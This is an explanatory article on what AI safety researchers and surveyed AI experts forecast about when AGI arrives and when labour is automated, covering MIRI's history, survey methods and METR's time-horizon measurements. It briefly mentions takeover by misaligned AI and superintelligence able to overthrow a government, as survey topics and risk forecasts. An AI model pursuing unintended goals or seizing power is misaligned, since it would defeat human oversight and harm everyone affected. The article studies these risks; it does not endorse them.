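# What AI safety researchers say about AI timelines and the automation of human labour

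## Who AI safety researchers are and what their forecasts are about

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe and how people might prevent it. The worst catastrophes, human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, are called existential risks. Much of the technical work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Researchers distinguish it from capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

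People in the field also put a good deal of effort into forecasting when AI will reach particular levels of ability, since a danger five years away calls for different preparations from one fifty years away. They call these forecasts AI timelines. A timeline is usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached a stated level. Someone who gives 2035 therefore thinks AI is as likely to miss that date as to meet it. The level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.

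The median (the middle answer) summarises a group's forecasts better than the mean, because a few very late dates raise the mean. In autumn 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, polled most of its own researchers. The median answer was nine years to AGI and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52.

### The people and their camps

The title "AI safety researcher" requires no particular degree or licence, and the people called by it do quite different jobs. Some work on safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they test and train the same models that their companies sell. Others work at independent institutes such as MIRI and Redwood Research. Some are university scientists, and two pioneers of modern machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did much to bring the field's concerns to the public in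 2023. The rest are campaigners, who share the researchers' concerns but work to persuade people rather than do research.

Where someone works is only a rough guide to what they think. People in the field tend to sort one another into camps, but these overlap and have no formal membership.

The camp around MIRI believes that building superintelligence with today's knowledge would probably cause human extinction, and it wants development to stop. PauseAI, a protest movement, campaigns for something similar through demonstrations and lobbying. Anthropic's staff and sympathisers form another camp. They take the danger seriously but have tended to be more supportive of racing to the frontier of AI than other safety researchers are, and they probably don't share a single worldview beyond that.

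A larger network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The network is centred on two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. It accounts for about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk, according to one guess from inside the field. Academic machine-learning researchers form another group and treat safety as a problem within their own science. The last group is looser and studies what happens when many AI systems, firms and governments interact, whereas most alignment research looks at a single system. Members of this group admit that nobody has defined it well.

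The camps matter for reading any survey. Organisers invite people they know, and a meeting full of one camp will return that camp's dates.

People's timelines also partly determine whether they go into AI safety or AI ethics. Many researchers who study the harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions or intrusive surveillance, call themselves AI ethicists. They often doubt that AGI is close, and some think AI safety is part of what drives companies to build it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make this charge under the acronym TESCREAL. Someone who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to spend a career on preventing an AI catastrophe, so safety researchers would give earlier dates than AI experts at large even if every safety researcher reasoned well.

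### What counts as the event

Two people who both forecast "2035" may be predicting different events. The field uses at least five terms for the level of AI being forecast, and the example of a barber's job helps show how the terms differ.

| Term | What it requires | Must a machine be able to replace a barber? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do | Usually not, though some definitions include manual jobs |
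| Transformative AI | AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did | Not necessarily |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | No |

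HLMI is the term used by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. AGI is the loosest of the five terms. Under one definition in use in 2026, a system is AGI once it could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Physical jobs such as barber, builder and waiter may well make up more than the remaining 10%, in which case AGI by this definition would require good robots. A forecaster who expects robots to lag will give it a later date than AGI for desk work, even if they agree with other forecasters about how capable the software will be.

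Researchers disagree about how long after human-level AI superintelligence would arrive. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems whose abilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. If that is right, the date of AGI matters mostly because superintelligence would follow soon after.

Most of these definitions concern whether a machine could do a job (feasibility), not whether anyone uses one to do it (adoption). Suppose that in 2034 a company demonstrates a robot that cuts hair better than a good barber and at a lower cost, including the price of the machine and its upkeep. Barbering is then automatable, but adoption might take another twenty years or stop partway. The company still has to build factories to mass-produce the robots, and a licensing board has to decide whether to allow them. A barber with four years left on his lease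 might keep his shop open until it ends, and some of his customers come for the conversation. If machines could also do every other job by 2034, a researcher who had forecast full automation of labour for that year would be right, even though nearly every barber was still working.

Adoption can also come before feasibility. A chain of salons might install a machine that cuts hair worse than a barber does, because it costs a third as much. The barber would then lose his job before it counted as automated under the definitions.

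Transformative AI is the only one of the five terms defined by AI's effect on the economy, so forecasters have to consider adoption when they predict it, but not when they predict HLMI.

### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about AI safety researchers and automation often confuse what the researchers expect to happen, what they want to happen, what their work causes, and whose interests it serves. Each question needs different evidence. Surveys and published forecasts are evidence of what researchers expect. The best evidence of what they want is what they say they would choose and what they campaign for. Judging the effects of their research takes history and economics, and a researcher may be wrong about the effects of her own. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents and also make the chatbot easier to sell.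 Interests can also differ from wishes, since someone who owns shares in an AI company stands to gain from rapid automation even if she would vote against it.

The easiest mistake is to confuse what someone expects with what they want. A doctor who expects AGI in 2060 may wish it would arrive in time to help her current patients. Another person may expect it in 2030 and worry about it.

Both attitudes appear in MIRI's history. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "a very live possibility" that AGI was only a few years away, and asked governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2000, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had wanted to hasten AI's arrival. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set 2010 as the target for an AI able to improve itself beyond human level, with 2005 "being preferable", but granted that this was not the most likely date.

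According to the footnotes of the 2024 update, MIRI's leaders would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence at all. They expect it soon and dread its coming that soon, but they want it eventually, so describing them as simply for or against advanced AI would leave out most of their view.

### From hastening AI to halting it

The idea behind these worries is older than the field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that AI beyond some threshold would be smart enough to make itself smarter, with each improvement leading to another. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* credits him with the phrase "intelligence explosion"; later writers called the same thing the Singularity. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected people to have the means to create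 superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He asked whether people could avoid this or, if not, guide events so as to survive.

On 1 January 2000, when he was twenty, Yudkowsky published his plan for bringing about the Singularity. He thought nanotechnology, which means engineering matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a smarter-than-human AI was the best hope of preventing this, so the AI had to come first. "We need to develop an AI fast," he wrote. He advised readers to be prepared to oppose or evade AI regulation, and noted that the project might have to move to Australia or China. The automation of labour was a minor part of the plan. The first product was to be a tool that helped programmers find bugs, because he did not want to build an industry on replacing human experts. He also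 listed truck drivers who had lost their jobs among the audiences whose reactions the movement would need to worry about.

That July he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. MIRI now says the founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to its 2024 update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

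The update puts the change of direction at around 2003, but documents from the time suggest that it came in stages. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals. In April 2001, when the institute announced that it had become a tax-exempt charity, the founders had noticed the problem but were still in a hurry. According to the notice, which survives in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, and its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity".

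In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that his hurry to build AI ended late in 2002, when he realised that the designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they made sense, would have killed him and everyone else. Until then he had argued, as many AI developers still do, that a project that delays for the sake of safety will lose to projects that don't care about it. He decided that this didn't justify going ahead with a design that might be fatal, because beating rivals to a disaster does not prevent it. He resolved to build nothing until he knew it was safe. He wrote this account six years later and had more reason than anyone to make his change of mind vivid, but he also says on his website that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is completely obsolete.

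The institute was slower to update its public wording. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted its description of itself that April as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". When a puzzled reader wrote in about a sentence still on its web page about accelerating the Singularity, the institute replied that the sentence was out of date. Critics who quote such pages are quoting real documents, but the pages are poor evidence of the institute's aims after 2003.

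By 2010 outsiders described the institute's mission differently. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it as lowering the risks of creating AI far more capable than humans. The Singularity Institute still hoped for such an AI. In a briefing paper it recommended developing AI with reliably benevolent motives, and argued that a treaty to restrict the technology would be hard to enforce because of its benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. Other organisations also took up the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute opened in 2014. The Singularity Institute took its present name in 2013 and turned to the mathematics of alignment, then in 2017 to a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares,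 who then led the institute, wrote that this programme had largely failed.

MIRI then reversed its position a second time, on the treaty. It gave two reasons in 2024. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and after the release of ChatGPT the public and politicians had listened to warnings of extinction far more readily than those leaders had expected. MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, ahead of research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI, which had grown out of a plan to move faster than regulators, drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

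## When surveyed safety researchers expect AGI

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked the people coming when they expected AGI. The Summit is an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. Fifty-nine respondents let the organisers publish their answers. The median respondent thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

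### The Summit survey

The organisers counted AI as AGI once it could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." All respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, and 48 also gave a year for a 25% chance.

| | Year of 50% chance | Year of 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59 | 48 |
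| Median | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean | 2034 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Earliest and latest answer | 2027 and 2045 | 2026 and 2040 |

Nearly three quarters of respondents (73%) put a 50% chance of AGI at 2035 or earlier, and 22% put it at 2030 or earlier. These figures show how much respondents differ from one another but not how unsure each one is, since someone who answered 2033 may still see a fair chance of waiting until 2060. Answers to the 25% question give some idea of that uncertainty. Roughly speaking, the median respondent saw a 25% chance of AGI within about four years of the survey and another 25% chance over the following three years. Respondents were not asked for a 75% year, so the survey doesn't show how long they think AGI might take if progress is slower than they expect.

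Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer jobs, and expected robots to be the bottleneck for AGI. Another said that many arguments for slower timelines are really about how long AI takes to spread through the economy, which the definition leaves out.

The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risks, but only slightly. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the link may be weaker still.

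When respondents expected AGI made more difference to what they wanted the field to work on. They rated several areas of work from −2 (much less work) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-run future good as well as survivable, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers never intended, averaged −0.14, which is surprising because the field developed around concern about this danger. The negative average came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

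Respondents could also pick up to three sub-fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15% picking it. One respondent would have added a slowdown, pause or moratorium as a separate category and scored it "much more".

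### Objections to the sample

The sharpest criticism came from a researcher in the field, who disliked what he called an echo chamber. He said the organisers chose guests partly because they shared the views of the network around Constellation and Trajan House, had them read memos by some of the network's most central people, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety agree on. He also found the resource question confusing. Some people may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and given something a negative score to offset their positive scores. If so, the score of −0.14 for misaligned AI is hard to interpret.

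The organiser who replied accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. He agreed that the memos had an effect but thought the critic overstated it. The organisers had recommended a few memos at the start, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. He also thought many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though he did not have the full data.

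Memos about human takeover could easily have raised the score for human takeover, but they are less likely to have changed anyone's AGI date by much. The guest list matters more for the dates. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five camps outside that network were decently represented. Another critic objected that a gathering this large averages the views of the field's few leading thinkers with those of many people who are not leaders. He would have judged the meeting's diversity by whether each camp's strongest critics of the consensus were invited.

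### What published AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey since 2016 of people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most of them do not work on safety, so their answers are a useful comparison with those of safety researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of each round, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the dates forecast in the latest round in October 2026. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

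| Round | Researchers | 50% chance that machines can do every task (HLMI) | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 | about 55 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 in the occupations column come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The date for 2016 is less exact because it is based on the median researcher's answer of 100 years, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whereas the other dates in the table combine everyone's answers using a more complex method.

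AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given chance of being reached, such as 50%, and asks others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. It turns each person's answers into a curve that rises over time, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average crosses 50%. It also tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the dates leave out delays from events such as a world war.

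Surveyed researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Their forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of that jump might reflect a change in who answered, since AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023. But the date moved another five years earlier in 2024, when the venues stayed the same.

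The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, about 10%, before it removed people it had invited by mistake. When Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, presented the previous round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that only 15% had responded and that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts had checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups it could compare, but it doesn't show what the people who didn't respond believe. Any such bias matters less for trends if the same sort of people don't respond each time.

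The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Frontier AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents, so their staff are probably under-represented. If these staff expect AGI earlier than academics do, a representative sample of AI researchers would give a date earlier than 2042.

### The 56-year gap

In the table, the researchers' date for full automation is 56 years later than their date for HLMI, but it should be no later. AI Impacts sets the same standard for both, that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks. A barber, for example, cuts hair, sweeps the floor, takes payments and talks about football. Machines that could do every task could therefore do every occupation.

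AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so the gap does not mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the samples run to hundreds or thousands of people and the occupations date has come out decades later in every round. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and suggest that differences in the definitions and in how they put the questions may contribute.

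The wording of the question may affect researchers' answers in a few ways. "Every task" is abstract, and a machine-learning researcher may think of the kind of task used to test AI models. "Every occupation" brings particular people to mind, probably in the hardest cases, such as a nursery teacher or a priest. Some respondents may also confuse feasibility with adoption when they think about jobs. A researcher who answers 2150 because plenty of customers will always want a human barber is answering a question about demand, which AI Impacts did not ask. These explanations don't show which date is closer to what researchers would say after an hour's thought. Many of them may not have a settled view, in which case their answer depends partly on the wording.

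Quoting a single date from these surveys can mislead. In the same survey, AI researchers expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2042 but did not expect all jobs to be automated until 2098. A campaigner for urgent regulation could accurately quote the first date, and someone who thinks the whole subject is overblown could accurately quote the second, but an audience that heard only one would be misled.

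*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by AI Impacts, found that the earlier dates, those for tasks, had received far more coverage than the dates for occupations, and proposed a single estimate that combines the two. AI Impacts itself had led with the task date, 2059, in its summary of the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and admitted in brackets that this was "biasedly not including" the occupation answers.

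Some accounts give both dates but misstate what they refer to. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* took the later date, 2116, as a sign of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation", but both dates are about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses the same dates to show how much wording matters, but describes HLMI as AI that can do *most* human professions as well as a typical human. That is a far easier target than AI Impacts' own definition, and it makes the gap between the dates look much less strange than it is.

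Wording does not always have as large an effect as it did on these researchers' dates, which varied by 69 years. In 2023 AI Impacts asked the same researchers, in four ways, about the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

### How far apart the two groups are

Safety leaders seem to expect AGI only nine years before other AI researchers do, in 2033 rather than 2042. That gap overstates their disagreement in some ways. The Summit's definition allows a machine to fail at almost 10% of roles, while HLMI has to beat people at every task, and the last few tasks could take years. AI Impacts also asked its question 14 months earlier, and AI improved a good deal in between. On the other hand, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore major disruptions and the Summit's organisers did not,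 so a Summit respondent who thought a war or a treaty might delay AGI would have given a later date.

However, the two groups' dates, 2033 and 2098, are 65 years apart, and the spread of answers suggests a real difference that no rewording would remove. In the 2024 reanalysis, which combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, the years by which the middle half of researchers saw a 50% chance ran from around 2045 to after 2120. At the Summit, the middle half of answers fell within five years of one another, and nobody gave a date after 2045. An easier definition would bring the published researchers' dates forward, but it probably would not narrow their range from 75 years to five.

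Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a third group, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

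Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert in the institute's survey considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of about 40%, which would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, because the two medians need not come from the same person, but it shows that 2050 is not quite comparable with the Summit's 2033.

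The institute's definition is also stricter in some respects and looser in others. In every mainly non-physical occupation, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The company that makes it must also have put it on sale. However, it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour, and it needs no robots. The institute asked when most of its panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects colleagues to argue about it for five years should add those five years to her answer. Even with generous allowances for these differences, the panel's experts expect AGI well after the Summit respondents do, although the institute's definition doesn't require robots, a requirement that led several Summit respondents to give later dates.

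In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, about 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech. Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Because this definition doesn't mention jobs or costs, respondents could easily say that AGI already existed. The sample is also too small and informal to put much weight on.

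### Selection

People who expect AGI late have less reason to go into AI safety, and this alone could make the safety field's median date much earlier than that of AI researchers as a whole. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI around 2035 and the other 700 expect it around 2080. If one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second find the danger pressing enough to move into safety, the safety field will have 30 people who expect AGI around 2035 and seven who expect it around 2080. Its median date will be 2035, 45 years before the median of 2080 for all 1,000 researchers, although nobody has changed their mind.

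The real numbers are unknown, but this kind of filtering must explain some of the difference between the Summit and AI Impacts' sample. Invitations then filter the field again. People in the field also spend their days with others who expect AGI soon, which could teach them things that outsiders miss or make them overconfident. It isn't possible to tell which from a survey of their predicted dates.

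Selection also affects the groups that look neutral. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do. For example, a student who thought in 2015 that neural networks were a dead end probably did not go on to publish papers about them.

The safety researchers' dates may still be right. In the example, the 30 people who expect AGI around 2035 could be correct and the other 700 researchers mistaken. But selection is a reason not to treat the safety researchers' agreement as evidence, because it would have produced that agreement whether or not they were right.

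Forecasts that can already be checked are better evidence, and so far people who expected fast progress have been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The result is convenient for Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he found that he had also underestimated progress.

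The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had the same problem while its survey was still open. The survey asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model from Anthropic.

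This record is a reason for outsiders to move their estimates some way towards the safety researchers' dates, but not all the way. After 18 months of rapid progress, anyone who habitually guesses early will look more skilled than they are, and forecasting next year's software tasks well is only modest evidence that someone can predict when machines could do 90% of jobs.

Many of the Summit's guests would probably give earlier years now than they did in February, and so might the researchers in AI Impacts' latest round, whose answers are nearly two years old. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with it. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,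 so outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described a field whose worst fears had moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were changing their views too far too fast.

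## Forecasts by individual researchers and the reasoning behind them

METR's report led several well-known forecasters to change their dates within a fortnight. They included the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

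Other researchers have forecast different events, and some of their figures are several years old.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance by 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
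| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2023 | AGI | Gave no date |

Bengio and Cotra gave these figures before most of the progress that changed the other researchers' forecasts, so the table is a poor guide to what either thinks now.

### How the forecasts have moved

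Kokotajlo and Lifland are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Lifland, in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, 2027 was only their most likely single year and their medians were somewhat later, though many readers took 2027 as their median.

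A forecaster's most likely year can easily differ from her median year. Suppose she gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 5%, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030.

Kokotajlo's dates then moved later, and then earlier again. At the start of 2026 his median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. This milestone is easier than the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April he moved the date up to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he settled on 2027. Lifland's median for the same event moved further, from about 2030 to 2027.

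The group's members also put the chance at between 35% and 65% that, before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, a little lower than they do, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

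Christiano's forecast attracted attention partly because of his career. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and was later head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the median would fall around the middle of 2028, but his forecast doesn't imply that it would stay the same. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate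 AI research the way it already has mathematics.

All these forecasts describe what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, so someone who expects governments to halt AI development soon could still agree with them.

Cotra's best-known forecast, from 2020, is now mainly of historical interest. No AI system could then do much useful work alone, so she had little performance to extrapolate. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution that she called "biological anchors". She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend, to find the year when somebody could afford the training. Her median was around 2050. Two years later it had moved to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, according to a review of timelines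 by Convergence Analysis, a research group.

Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote after its November report that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her colleagues were more cautious in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier date. They called it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

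Yudkowsky objected to the biological anchors approach and has generally warned against naming dates. In 2023 he said AGI "could be three years. It could be 15 years", and that he did not expect it to take 50 unless civilisation suffered some giant catastrophe. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares likewise treat the outcome of building superintelligence as much easier to predict than when it will be built.

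### Extrapolating time horizons

METR has supplied the most widely used evidence for short timelines. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

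Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. For models released from 2024 onwards, the post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but warns that the acceleration could be an artefact. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

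In spring 2026 METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve), which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. AI would reach a one-month horizon after about 14 months, in mid-2027, if the horizon doubles every four months, and after about 24 months, in spring 2028, if it doubles every seven.

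The starting point is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for that model's time horizon, which is wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. At a four-month doubling time, the wait is about six months if the true horizon was 55 hours and about 17 months if it was 8.5 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

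A one-month horizon would not mean that AI could do a month of anybody's job. At 50% success, a model would fail half of its month-long tasks, and a project that needed five of them in a row, with nobody checking the work, would succeed about 3% of the time. The tasks are also mostly software. AI models passed half an hour on METR's tasks well before 2026, but barbers still give half-hour haircuts, which are hard for machines for reasons other than their length.

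Within software, the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times lower on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. From a base of 16 hours, that gives around 320 hours, or nearly two working months, on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the companies' work. AI would therefore already have passed the one-month mark on the easily checked tasks, but would reach it on the companies' work four to six months later than the mid-2027 date above.

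Researchers also do not agree on the horizon at which a company could do without programmers, or on whether one exists. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had therefore put more weight on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years usually rely on I. J. Good's idea of a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Those who accept this idea expect progress to be faster than past trends would suggest.

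The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies work. In August 2026 Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers at an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching 19 in spring 2028. The group's full model also includes the growth of computing power and the effect of automation on research speed, and users can change each assumption.

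Three months later, METR estimated the loop's current strength in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of an index, originally from the research group Epoch AI, that combines many test scores into one number. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the use of AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project uses.

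Under the group's own model, an effect this large had less than a 4% chance of occurring by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Speeding up progress 1.7 times takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait all night for an experiment to finish.

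Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
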